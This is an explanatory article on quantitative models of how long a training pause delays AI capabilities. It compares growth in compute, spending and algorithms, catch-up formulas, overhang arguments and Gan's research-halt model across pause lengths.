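# How long a training pause delays the arrival of AI capabilities: the quantitative models

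## What a training pause stops and what keeps growing

A training pause is a fixed-length halt to the development of AI models more capable than existing ones. Its supporters mostly want more time for safety research or regulation, and how much time they gain depends on more than the length of the pause. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals responding to an open letter. In the letter, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development.

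Suppose developers pause training for 12 months, and some capability would otherwise have arrived 18 months after the pause began. The capability arrives 12 months late if everything that produces it stops and later resumes where it left off, but on time if chips, money and ideas keep accumulating and the first training runs after the pause use all of them at once. Models in which only some inputs stop give delays between these two. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) analyzes a case in which an AI company stops all research on stronger models for 12 months while its supply of chips keeps growing. By the paper's formula, the capability due in month 18 arrives about 5 months late.

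### Effective compute and its parts

Most models of the delay measure capability by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for the quality of the algorithms that use it:

E = A × C

Here C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A is algorithmic efficiency, or how much a unit of training compute achieves relative to a base year. Because A has risen, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, although both took the same amount of compute to train.

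C is a running total, and K is the amount that developers spend per year. In steady exponential growth, the two rise at the same rate, but if training halts, K falls to zero while C stays where it was. So a pause stops one factor of E from growing without reducing existing capability.

Training compute is in turn the product of developers' spending on training and price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar of hardware buys. Because all these factors multiply, we can add their growth rates if we state them in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. Fivefold growth a year is 0.70 orders of magnitude, and tenfold growth is 1.

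| Input | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 3.5× | 0.54 | not stated |
| Price-performance | 1.49× | 0.17 | 0.13–0.22 |
| Training compute (the two above combined) | 5× | 0.70 | 0.60–0.78 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10× | 1.0 | 0.3–1.7 |
| Effective compute | 50× | 1.7 | 1.0–2.4 |

The central figures for spending, price-performance and training compute come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), as of November 2026. Multiplying the growth in spending (3.5 times) by the growth in price-performance (1.49 times) gives 5.2, close to the measured fivefold growth in training compute. Spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute, counted in orders of magnitude. The range for effective compute comes from varying only the algorithmic estimate.

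Older growth estimates are lower and now out of date. Epoch AI measured that training compute grew 4.1× a year between 2010 and May 2024. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated that the hardware and energy cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with an interval of 2.0× to 3.1×.

A pause is less likely to affect price-performance than any other input, because chipmakers also sell to customers who only run existing models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the leading developers. Price-performance has improved by an average of 49% a year, but very unevenly. Epoch AI reports that it rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over sales. A 12-month pause could therefore end with a given amount of computing power costing almost as much as before,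 or only half as much.

The stock of chips that builds up during a pause may also grow more slowly than training compute has. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5× a year (0.40 orders of magnitude), compared with 5× (0.70) for training compute. Some companies' spending on compute is rising faster than chip sales, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of November 2026. Training runs can outgrow the supply of chips for a while if companies give them a larger share of the chips they have, but Epoch AI argued in 2025 that this could sustain the fivefold trend for only another year or two. A calculation in which compute keeps growing 5× a year during a pause therefore probably overstates the catch-up afterward.

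### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency is the largest entry in the table and the least certain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with training compute alone, and attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to algorithms. Their central estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, but estimates from the three families ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold. In February 2026, Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, gave a higher best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. That guess covers all training compute, including post-training, a later stage with little public data in which developers teach a model to reason and follow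 instructions.

Other estimates fall on either side. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year, one of them from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold, based on a 2024 study. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or nearly 60-fold.

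"Catch-up" in that title means reaching a capability level that some earlier model had already reached. Most of these estimates track how much compute developers need to do this. Part of the reduction comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities but does not by itself produce new ones, so the relevant growth in A for a milestone that no model has yet reached is probably lower than the headline figures.

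How much a pause can slow progress depends on how fast algorithms improve. If training compute grows fivefold a year, algorithms supply 30% of the growth in effective compute when they improve twofold a year, 59% at tenfold and 71% at fiftyfold. Using benchmark data, Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and estimated that algorithms alone would add about 0.3 at fixed training compute (range 0.1 to 0.5). On that estimate, a pause that holds down compute but leaves research untouched might stop somewhat less than half of progress, if algorithms would keep improving at the same pace without the growth in compute.

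Algorithmic progress (A) and compute (C) are not fully separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer that language models use today. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale in the paper's experiments, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Some apparent algorithmic progress may therefore come from running a few old ideas on more compute, and that part would stall if compute stopped growing. The experiments were tiny by current standards, and the paper extrapolates from them over several orders of magnitude, so they are better evidence that this dependence exists than of how large it is. Researchers also need compute to test ideas, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025)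 models algorithmic progress as a spillover from investment in compute.

### Four things that people call a pause

"Pause" covers at least four policies, and they freeze different inputs.

| Policy | What stops | What keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| Training halt | Large training runs: K falls to zero and C stays flat | Algorithms, experiments, chips, price-performance, funds |
| Compute freeze | Growth in the compute that developers use for training and experiments | C, by a constant amount each year; algorithms, probably more slowly |
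| Research halt | Training, experiments and all other work on stronger models, so C and A both stay flat | Chips, price-performance, revenue |
| Lasting cut or cap | Part of the compute for capability work, with no end date | Every input, from a lower level or at a lower rate |

A training halt allows the most catch-up after it ends, because researchers keep finding better methods and companies keep buying chips during the halt, and the first run afterward can use both. Under a compute freeze, developers keep training on the hardware they already have, so new models still appear, but more slowly.

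The AI Futures Project's simplest option is a research halt, in which the government would require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. Companies could still stockpile training data for later, and their engineers would keep making existing models cheaper to run. The stockpiled data may matter more, since Epoch AI suspects that most of what counts as algorithmic progress is really better data. Companies would also keep earning revenue, which would pay for more chips. The AI Futures Project worries most about this build-up under a long international agreement, where compute that nobody is allowed to use for capability work becomes "dry tinder" for very fast progress once the agreement ends. Such unused potential is usually called an overhang.

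For a lasting cap, the same proposals reserve at least 70% of a company's compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. A variant restricts AI labour instead of compute by letting companies use only models at least nine months old in their AI research.

### Measuring the delay

Comparing these policies takes a milestone, meaning a fixed level of capability, and two dates for it: one with the pause and one without. The pause length, δ, is the time for which the restricted activity stops. The distance to the milestone, τ, runs from the start of the pause to the date on which the milestone would have arrived anyway. The net delay, D, is how much later it does arrive. Gan's 12-month research halt gives this timeline:

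| Month 0 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 23.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause starts | Pause ends | Milestone due without the pause | Milestone arrives |

Here δ is 12 months, τ is 18 months and D is 5.2 months. The recovered fraction, ρ = 1 − D/δ, is the share of the pause that developers later make up, which in this case is 0.56. It is zero with no catch-up and one with complete catch-up. It is negative if the delay exceeds the pause, as it would if restarting took extra time.

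A single pause can delay some capabilities much longer than others. In Gan's scenario, a company's compute quadruples every year, even during a pause, and quadrupling the compute for research doubles the speed of research. After a one-year pause, the company therefore resumes at twice its old speed. Progress that would have taken 18 months without the pause now takes 11.2, so the company recovers 6.8 of the 12 months it lost. But a capability that was just out of reach when the pause began arrives as soon as work resumes, the full 12 months late, because the company has had no time to use the extra speed.

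If the halt begins at the start of the scenario, the formula simplifies to D = log₂(2^τ + 2^δ − 1) − τ, with all times in years. The 2 is the factor by which research speed grows each year. The research speedup from better models cancels out because the company passes through the same capability levels with or without the halt.

A lasting cap reverses the pattern. Gan also works through a cap that cuts capability research from half of the company's compute to 7.7%, chosen so that the last milestone again slips by no more than a year:

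| Distance to the milestone (τ) | Delay from a 12-month research halt | Delay from the lasting cap |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 12 months | almost 0 |
| 6 months | 9.3 months | 6.5 months |
| 12 months | 7.0 months | 9.9 months |
| 18 months | 5.2 months | 12 months |

The company loses time on every step under the cap, so the total delay grows as it advances. Under the halt, it loses time once, at the beginning, and later recovers some of it. People could therefore rank the two policies differently depending on whether they care about the next model or about AI that outperforms top experts, the last milestone in this scenario.

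Gan's 18 months and the other inputs are judgments, many taken from the AI Futures Project, and the delay depends on them. For example, if the company's compute grew 2.5× a year, like the chips sold worldwide, the milestone due in month 18 would arrive 6.7 months late instead of 5.2.

Under a training halt, too, the delay depends on how far off a capability was when the halt began. A capability that needs a large training run and was due in month 3 of a 12-month halt can't arrive before month 12, so it is at least nine months late, even if capabilities due after the halt arrive on time.

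## Counting the delay with constant growth rates

How long a training pause delays AI capabilities depends on how much progress continues during the pause. The simplest estimate assumes that every input to AI normally grows at a constant rate, and that a pause stops the growth of some inputs without affecting the rest.

### Two limiting models

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman describes two extreme cases. In one, developers return to an underlying curve of possible progress as soon as the pause ends, so a capability due after the pause arrives on time. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a 12-month pause makes every later capability 12 months late. Stein-Perlman thinks the real effect is somewhere between the two, but doesn't know where.

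Developers can recover lost time only to the extent that progress comes from work that continues during the pause. Nvidia can design better chips whether or not OpenAI is training a model, but nobody gains experience of running very large training runs while such runs are banned. Stein-Perlman expects a run of 10²⁸ FLOP to go better if the developer did one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. He also asks whether a developer could do a run of 10²⁸ FLOP quickly, without wasting much of the compute. Such a run would use about 20 times the compute of Grok 4, an increase that would take nearly two years at the recent growth rate. If developers can make such leaps, they can catch up to where they would have been without the pause, but not if each run depends on lessons from a slightly smaller one.

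New models also help produce their successors by speeding up research, bringing in revenue and investment, attracting staff and generating data. Much of this help weakens when no new models appear, so Stein-Perlman considers full catch-up even less realistic than it first seems.

### A formula for the cases in between

Suppose effective compute normally grows by g orders of magnitude a year, and a share w of that growth continues during the pause. If developers can use the accumulated gains as soon as training resumes, the delay follows in three steps:

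1. During the pause no new models appear, but unused gains of w × g × δ orders of magnitude build up.
2. When the pause ends, effective compute jumps by that amount.
3. After the jump, it grows at the old rate g.

A milestone due at time τ needs g × τ orders of magnitude of growth. If the jump is large enough, the milestone arrives on the day the pause ends, δ − τ late. Otherwise developers still have g × (τ − wδ) to go, which takes them τ − wδ, and the milestone arrives (1 − w)δ late. The net delay is whichever of the two is larger:

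D = max(δ − τ, (1 − w)δ)

The recovered fraction is therefore ρ = min(w, τ/δ). Setting w to one or zero gives Stein-Perlman's two extremes. The growth rate g no longer appears, so faster AI progress doesn't change the delay unless it also changes the share that continues.

A rough estimate from an online forum is that algorithms matter about as much as Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, so a six-month pause would add six months at today's level of capability and remove three at higher levels. This is the formula with w = 0.5, which gives a net delay of three months.

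For distant milestones, developers recover the same fraction of the pause whatever its length, so a two-year pause delays these milestones twice as long as a one-year pause. Developers may recover a smaller share of longer pauses if research results don't accumulate at a constant exponential rate. A given pause also delays all milestones beyond a certain point equally, because growth after the pause is no faster than before and developers gain nothing further once they have used up the jump. In Gan's scenario, by contrast, a company resumes at twice its old speed, so it recovers more and more of the pause as it advances.

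The assumption that the gains are usable at once matters mainly for capabilities due soon. If a pause lasts 12 months and the first new training run takes another three, nothing that depends on that run arrives until at least 15 months after the pause began. Milestones due much later don't slip past the date the formula gives, because training runs would have taken time without the pause too.

Few pauses would stop an input completely and leave the others untouched. For partial slowdowns, we can calculate w by multiplying each input's normal growth rate by the fraction that continues, adding the results and dividing by g. If every input grew at half its normal rate, w would again be 0.5.

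### A 12-month pause in numbers

Suppose price-performance grows by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, spending on training by 0.45 and algorithmic efficiency by 0.50, for a total of 1.10. If spending stops growing for a year and the other two continue, w is 0.65/1.10, or 0.59, and distant milestones arrive 4.9 months late. The table repeats the calculation with other inputs frozen, and then with the current central rates of 0.17, 0.54 and 1.0.

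| What stops growing for 12 months | w, illustrative rates | Delay | w, current rates | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 0.59 | 4.9 months | 0.68 | 3.8 months |
| Algorithms | 0.55 | 5.5 months | 0.42 | 7.0 months |
| Spending and algorithms | 0.14 | 10.4 months | 0.10 | 10.8 months |

At current rates, effective compute would normally grow about 52-fold in a year. If spending stops growing during a one-year pause, better chips and algorithms still provide a 15-fold gain, which developers can use when the pause ends. They are then behind by a factor of 3.5, equal to 3.8 months of growth at the normal rate. Capabilities due in roughly the first eight months of the pause all become reachable on the day it ends, so one due in month 6 is six months late.

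Algorithms now account for more of the total than in the illustration, so freezing them causes a longer delay and freezing spending a shorter one. But the rate of algorithmic improvement is the least certain of the three. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates it at only about 1.6-fold a year for models of fixed size trained on fixed amounts of data. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold, Epoch AI's best guess is 10-fold, and MIRI's estimate is nearly 60-fold.

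| Algorithmic improvement per year | Delay if spending stops growing | Delay if algorithms stop improving | Delay if both stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 7.1 months | 2.7 months | 9.7 months |
| 3.5× | 5.2 months | 5.2 months | 10.4 months |
| 10× | 3.8 months | 7.0 months | 10.8 months |
| 60× | 2.6 months | 8.5 months | 11.2 months |

If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, they improve as fast as spending grows, so freezing either one causes the same delay. The delay from freezing both barely depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress, because price-performance contributes little under any estimate. If a policy freezes only one, the choice of estimate can change the delay by a factor of about three.

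Smaller disagreements about measurement change the delay much less. Ho and colleagues' central estimate rises from sixfold to ninefold a year if they look only at models at the frontier of algorithmic quality rather than of capability. A spending freeze then causes a delay of 3.9 months instead of 4.4.

### What happens to spending

Price-performance and algorithms can improve while training stops, but developers decide again how much to spend on training when the pause ends. By then they may have saved money and bought chips, or lost customers. Spending's effect on the delay depends on how far the budget for the first new runs falls below its old trend. At current growth rates, a shortfall of one order of magnitude adds seven months to the delay, which is equivalent to 2.1 months for each halving of the budget relative to that trend.

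The table assumes that price-performance and algorithms keep improving at their usual rates during a 12-month pause, and that spending returns to growing 3.5-fold a year afterwards. The delays are for milestones due after the pause.

| Spending after the pause | Budget relative to the start of the pause | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to its old trend at once | 3.5× | none |
| Has grown as fast as industry purchases of AI chips | 1.7× | 2.2 months |
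| Resumes from its old level | 1× | 3.8 months |
| Has fallen by half | 0.5× | 5.9 months |
| Resumes from its old level, but would have reached a ceiling in month 12 anyway | 1×, rising to the ceiling of 3.5× by month 24 | 3.8 months for a milestone due in month 12, 1.9 in month 18, none from month 24 |

A complete return to trend requires data centers as well as money. Gigawatt-scale data centers take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a similar figure for a major chip factory upgrade. A data center ordered on the first day of a 12-month pause is therefore unlikely to open before the pause ends. The compute available then depends mostly on orders placed before the pause, which makes a quick recovery from a short pause more plausible. If companies order less during the pause, the shortage will appear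 later, perhaps a year after training resumes.

A more cautious assumption is that training budgets grow during the pause at the same rate as the industry's spending on chips. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year and price-performance improves 1.49-fold, so spending must be growing about 1.7-fold. At that rate, developers would resume training with about half the budget they would otherwise have had.

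Budgets could also shrink. During a training halt, companies can keep selling their existing models, but some of their sales growth comes from releasing better ones, and investors pay partly for the promise of better models. OpenAI recently had disappointing sales and a funding problem at the same time, although a pause did not cause them. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, when the company had expected nearly 20% more. OpenAI had also reportedly cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. If a developer's training budget fell by a third during a pause, as that target did, distant milestones would arrive 5.0 months late instead of 3.8. The delay would exceed the pause itself only if the budget fell about 15-fold.

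A ceiling on spending has the opposite effect. If spending was about to stop growing anyway, a freeze takes away less growth. Developers reach the ceiling later, but then have the same budget they would have had without the pause.

Such a ceiling may not be far off. Anthropic's compute spending, which is growing fourfold a year, came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At that pace, its annual spending would pass $1 trillion in a little over two years. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expected the whole industry's annual capital expenditure to approach that amount in 2026. In the same article's example, the top two developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. They would hold about 80% within five years. After that, fourfold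 growth would require capital expenditure to more than double every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

This is more likely to be a slowdown than a hard stop, since the supply of chips would keep growing. A pause shortly before the slowdown would still delay milestones far enough beyond it by less than the 3.8 months in the table.

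### Which frozen input leaves the largest overhang

The constant-growth formula assumes that an order of magnitude gained from chips, money or algorithms is equally useful and equally quick to obtain after the pause. Maxime Riché's *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* (2023) drops the second assumption. It models how fast AI would progress at its peak, during a "takeoff" that begins once AI can do most cognitive work, and how slowing different inputs beforehand would change that peak speed.

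In the model, capability is the sum of the logarithms of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Each can improve only by a limited amount, and the improvement still available is its overhang. The takeoff starts when capability reaches the equivalent of 10³⁶ FLOP. Before then, developers use up the same percentage of each remaining overhang per year. Afterward, AI removes most of the bottlenecks and the overhangs shrink much faster, at speeds that depend on practical delays such as the time it takes to build a supercomputer.

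Because the threshold is fixed, developers who reach it having used less of one pool must have used more of the others. If a pause holds back software, they reach the threshold later, with more money and better chips but much of the software pool unused. Riché expects that overhang to cause the fastest takeoff, because the software pool is the largest and the quickest to use up.

Investment adds to the effect. A developer can use the computers that trained a model to run many copies of it as AI researchers, and a larger training budget means more copies. Riché assumes that a 100-fold increase in investment allows 10 times as many copies, and that these copies together do about three times as much research.

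Riché modeled a pause indirectly, by making developers use up the investment pool three times as fast before the takeoff. He argued that a software pause would have similar effects. The peak rate rose from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year without the extra AI researchers, and from 24 to 52 with them. Riché chose several parameters more or less arbitrarily and calls the figures illustrative rather than predictive, so the direction of the effect deserves more attention than its size.

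Tom Davidson, who developed the takeoff model that Riché used for calibration, objected to the fixed investment pool. The amount developers could spend on a training run depends on how many AI chips exist, and Davidson pointed out that this amount was doubling every couple of years. It would keep growing during a pause that froze actual spending, so Riché's model probably understates the overhang from freezing spending relative to the overhang from freezing software.

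A higher peak speed shortens the delay only slightly. Ten orders of magnitude of progress would take five months at a steady 24 orders a year, and 2.3 months at 52. Doubling the peak speed would therefore save less than three months over those ten orders, and nothing before the takeoff. Until the takeoff, software progress in Riché's model continues from where it stopped, because nobody found new methods during the pause. For milestones before the takeoff, freezing algorithms still causes the longer delay at current rates, as in the constant-growth table.

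### Whether overhang cancels a pause

Some critics of a pause argue that it gains no time. *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains their argument using the example of a six-month pause: hardware improves during the pause, companies rush to use it afterward, and AI makes six months of progress in one jump, so the pause only replaces gradual progress with sudden progress. More recently, a 2026 work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, cited by Gan, lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

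The argument holds exactly only if w is 1, and then only for capabilities due after the pause. At current rates, if only hardware price-performance improves during a six-month pause, distant milestones arrive 5.4 months late. If spending also returns to trend but algorithms stand still, they arrive 3.5 months late. The delay disappears completely only if algorithms improve at full speed throughout the pause, spending returns to trend immediately, and the experience developers miss does not set them back.

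A looser version of the claim might be that developers recover at least 90% of the pause. This allows a loss of about 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. The looser claim would be false if spending grew 2.3-fold during a one-year pause instead of 3.5-fold, or if algorithms improved 6.6-fold instead of tenfold.

In *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2023), Robert M argues that critics need strong evidence for this claim. A pause directly stops progress, while catch-up growth is a second-order effect. Second-order effects sometimes outweigh first-order ones, but he thinks the starting presumption should be that they don't. He expects a pause to reduce demand for every input, so that companies invest less in chips, research and infrastructure, and fewer people enter the field. Many of the remaining steps must also happen one after another, so working through an overhang could take nearly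 as long as the progress would have taken without a pause. He would find a sharp jump less surprising if the pause held back only one input.

A commenter on the post replied with a calculation for a three-year pause. Three new generations of Nvidia chips would give 64 times as much compute for the same money, algorithms would contribute another factor of 64, and spending would grow eightfold, for a total of about 32,000. Most of that growth would have happened without the pause too, so the total doesn't measure how much time developers have recovered. The commenter assumed that spending would double each year during the pause, while the historical trend is tripling each year. On those numbers, w is about 0.9 and distant milestones arrive nearly four months late. This is close to full catch-up, but only if algorithms and chips lose no speed. The hardware figure also looks too high today, because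 price-performance growing at 49% a year improves only 3.3-fold in three years.

Robert M answered that Nvidia's plans depend on the demand it expects, and asked what would happen to spending if the pause lasted ten years. The critics' argument about chips is stronger if the pause is short, because the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and demand from everyone else would continue. Robert M's argument gets stronger for longer pauses, and as OpenAI and Anthropic take a larger share of the chips.

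Algorithms are harder to judge, because researchers may find fewer improvements when they can't train larger models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Still, if algorithms improved at half their usual rate, measured in orders of magnitude, during a 12-month pause, distant milestones would arrive 3.5 months late even if spending had fully returned to trend.

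The delay also depends on how the pause ends. Stein-Perlman argues that a restriction on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if developers can largely catch up and the restriction also ends suddenly, or developers evade it. If a government gradually raises a ceiling on training runs, developers can't immediately use everything they have accumulated, and the delay lasts longer.

A pause could bring a distant milestone forward only if w were greater than 1, that is, if the inputs grew faster during the pause than they would have without it. This might happen if developers moved staff from large training runs to the search for better algorithms. But if spending stopped growing for a year, researchers would have to improve algorithms 35-fold that year, instead of tenfold, to prevent a delay. Stein-Perlman doubts that doing less work on training runs would lead to much more work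 on algorithms, since developers already had strong reasons to look for better algorithms before the pause.

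## Why longer pauses recover a smaller share

If growth rates are constant and the milestone is far enough away, developers recover the same share of a pause however long it lasts. But in Gan's model of a research halt, a company makes up 61% of a six-month pause by the end of the 18-month scenario and only 28% of a five-year pause.

In the constant-growth formula, the chips that arrive during a pause make effective compute jump as soon as the pause ends. In Gan's model, those chips speed up research once it resumes, but the company still has to do all the research it missed.

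### Research as a fixed amount of work

Gan's scenario runs from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, rises from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second, at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is all the computing power the company has, including what it uses to serve customers, and x is the share that goes to capability research, normally half. The exponent ε, the elasticity, measures how strongly research speed responds to compute. Gan sets it to 0.5, so four times the compute doubles the speed. The function φ(F) is the productivity of research assisted by a model of capability F. Gan assumes this productivity rises tenfold over the scenario.

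The second factor, (xK)^ε, is the company's research capacity. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so research capacity doubles every 12 months. Its growth rate, γ, is therefore ln 2, or 0.69 per year.

If we divide both sides of the equation by φ(F), the left side depends only on capability and the right side only on time. Moving from one capability level to another then takes a fixed amount of accumulated research capacity, whenever the company does the work. A pause doesn't change that amount, so whatever the company loses during the pause, it must make up after the milestone's original date. Counting time from the start of the pause:

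research capacity used between τ and τ + D = research capacity lost between 0 and δ

Relative to its starting value, research capacity at time t is e^(γt). Adding it up over time gives (e^(γ(τ+D)) − e^(γτ))/γ on the left and (e^(γδ) − 1)/γ on the right. Solving for the delay gives

D = (1/γ) ln[1 + e^(−γτ)(e^(γδ) − 1)]

The formula holds whenever the pause begins, because only the distance from its start to the milestone matters.

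We can check the result for a 12-month pause at the start of the scenario by counting research in months of work at the starting speed. The company loses 17.3 such months, more than 12 because research would have been speeding up. By month 18, when the last milestone was due, the company has 2.8 times its starting capacity, and by month 23.2 it has 3.8 times. At those speeds, it makes up the 17.3 months of work in 5.2 months.

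A company that pauses loses slow, early research and replaces it with faster, later research, so making up the loss takes less time than the pause did. The later a milestone was due, the less the pause delays it. After a 12-month pause, a milestone that was just out of reach when the pause began arrives the full 12 months late, while one due five years later arrives only about two weeks late. If nothing outside the company's research grows, γ is zero, each lost month takes a month to replace, and the delay D equals the pause length δ for every milestone.

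The time recovered can never exceed τ. Even an infinitely fast company couldn't reach the milestone before the pause ends, so the delay is at least δ − τ. The formula is also symmetric in δ and τ, so a company recovers 8.1 months of a 12-month pause by a milestone due in month 24, and the same amount of a 24-month pause by a milestone due in month 12.

### Why AI's help with research drops out

The formula doesn't contain φ(F), although AI's help accounts for most of the acceleration in the scenario. Without a pause, research becomes 28 times faster over the 18 months, of which compute growth contributes only a factor of 2.8.

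The company has the same help from AI at each capability level with or without the pause, so that help cancels out of the comparison and every step still requires the same amount of research capacity.

The feedback from AI to research still matters indirectly, because it helps determine when the milestone would have arrived without a pause. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper that uses the same equation, those original dates contain all the information about φ needed to calculate the delay. Two forecasters who disagree about how much AI speeds up research will therefore calculate the same delay if they agree on τ and γ. The same is true if they disagree about how quickly ideas become harder to find, provided the difficulty depends only on the capability reached.

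The cancellation fails if the company's researchers get help from AI that keeps improving during the pause, such as a rival's model, or if a rule restricts them to older models.

### From six months to five years

The table applies the formula to pauses of different lengths at the start of the scenario. It uses the last milestone, which is due in month 18.

| Pause | Research speed at restart | Time from restart to milestone | Net delay | Time recovered | Recovered fraction |
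|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4× | 14.4 months | 2.4 months | 3.6 months | 61% |
| 12 months | 2× | 11.2 months | 5.2 months | 6.8 months | 56% |
| 24 months | 4× | 6.5 months | 12.5 months | 11.5 months | 48% |
| 36 months | 8× | 3.6 months | 21.6 months | 14.4 months | 40% |
| 60 months | 32× | 1.0 month | 43.0 months | 17.0 months | 28% |

Gan's own figures agree with two of these rows. The risk paper gives 5.2 months for the 12-month pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a study of international pauses, a company reaches the last milestone in month 39.6 with a 36-month pause, which is 21.6 months late.

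A longer pause lets the company move faster afterward, but the extra speed can only shorten the time still needed to reach the milestone. Before the pause, the company was 18 months away. Two years of chip growth cut that to 6.5 months, so three more years can save at most another 6.5. Those three years save 5.5 months, and the other 30.5 months add to the delay.

Each extra month of pause therefore delays the milestone by more than the one before. The first month delays it by about 0.35 months, a month added to a one-year pause by a little over half a month, and a month added to a five-year pause by 0.95 months. Even when the pause is very short, the company recovers at most 65% of it by month 18.

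Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, would pause AI at the level of top human experts for five years, from 2035 to 2040. Gan's scenario ends at that level, so the table doesn't forecast what would follow Plan A. But if something was 18 months away, a five-year halt to research delays it by at least 42 months, whatever happens to compute. The 43 months in the table are close to that minimum.

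### Other distances and growth rates

According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for the stretch of progress that takes 18 months in the scenario have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. Gan also tests a 36-month version. With research capacity still doubling every year, the delays and recovered fractions are:

| Pause | Milestone due in month 9 | Month 18 | Month 36 |
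|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.8 months (36%) | 2.4 months (61%) | 0.9 months (85%) |
| 12 months | 8.1 months (33%) | 5.2 months (56%) | 2.0 months (83%) |
| 24 months | 17.7 months (26%) | 12.5 months (48%) | 5.5 months (77%) |
| 60 months | 51.4 months (14%) | 43.0 months (28%) | 27.4 months (54%) |

In every column, the recovered fraction falls as the pause gets longer. It falls slowly while the pause is much shorter than the distance to the milestone, so the constant-growth assumption of a fixed fraction is approximately right in those cases.

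If the transition from the Automated Coder to much stronger AI is fast, a pause at the Automated Coder should therefore cause a longer delay, because growing compute has less time to make up the loss.

Compute growth matters most for short pauses. The next table again uses the milestone due in month 18, with the elasticity still at 0.5.

| Growth of the company's compute | Delay from a 12-month pause | Delay from a 60-month pause |
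|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 60 months |
| 2× a year | 7.6 months | 45.9 months |
| 2.5× a year (as for AI chips sold worldwide) | 6.7 months | 44.5 months |
| 3× a year (as for OpenAI's compute spending) | 6.1 months | 43.7 months |
| 4× a year (Gan's scenario) | 5.2 months | 43.0 months |

Gan describes fourfold growth as a fast case. It matches the growth in compute and infrastructure spending at Anthropic, one of the fastest-growing labs, from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the same quarter of 2026.

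The delay from a 12-month pause more than doubles from the bottom row to the top, but the delay from a five-year pause barely changes across the rows where compute at least doubles each year. By then the company is working so fast that extra speed saves little time.

### What happens at later capability levels

A company recovers time after a pause by passing through later levels of capability faster. After a 12-month pause at the start of the scenario, it passes the first new levels in half the usual time. The speedup shrinks as the company advances, because research at later levels would have been fast anyway, but at the last milestone the company still moves about a third faster than it would have without the pause.

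A pause at the start delays the arrival of systems in the upper half of Gan's capability scale, but it also leaves researchers and governments less time to study systems at that level before the next ones appear. Without a pause, the company takes 2.9 months to cover the upper half. It takes 2.1 months after a 12-month pause, 1.4 months after a 24-month pause, and about a week after a five-year pause.

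Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* applies this to "critical windows", ranges of capability just below a dangerous level, where preparation does the most good. A pause that ends before the window delays it without lengthening it. If progress after the pause is faster than normal as it catches up, the window becomes shorter. Calero expects it to shorten more after a longer pause, and less if it lies further beyond the pause's end, because the accumulated advantage has more time to run out.

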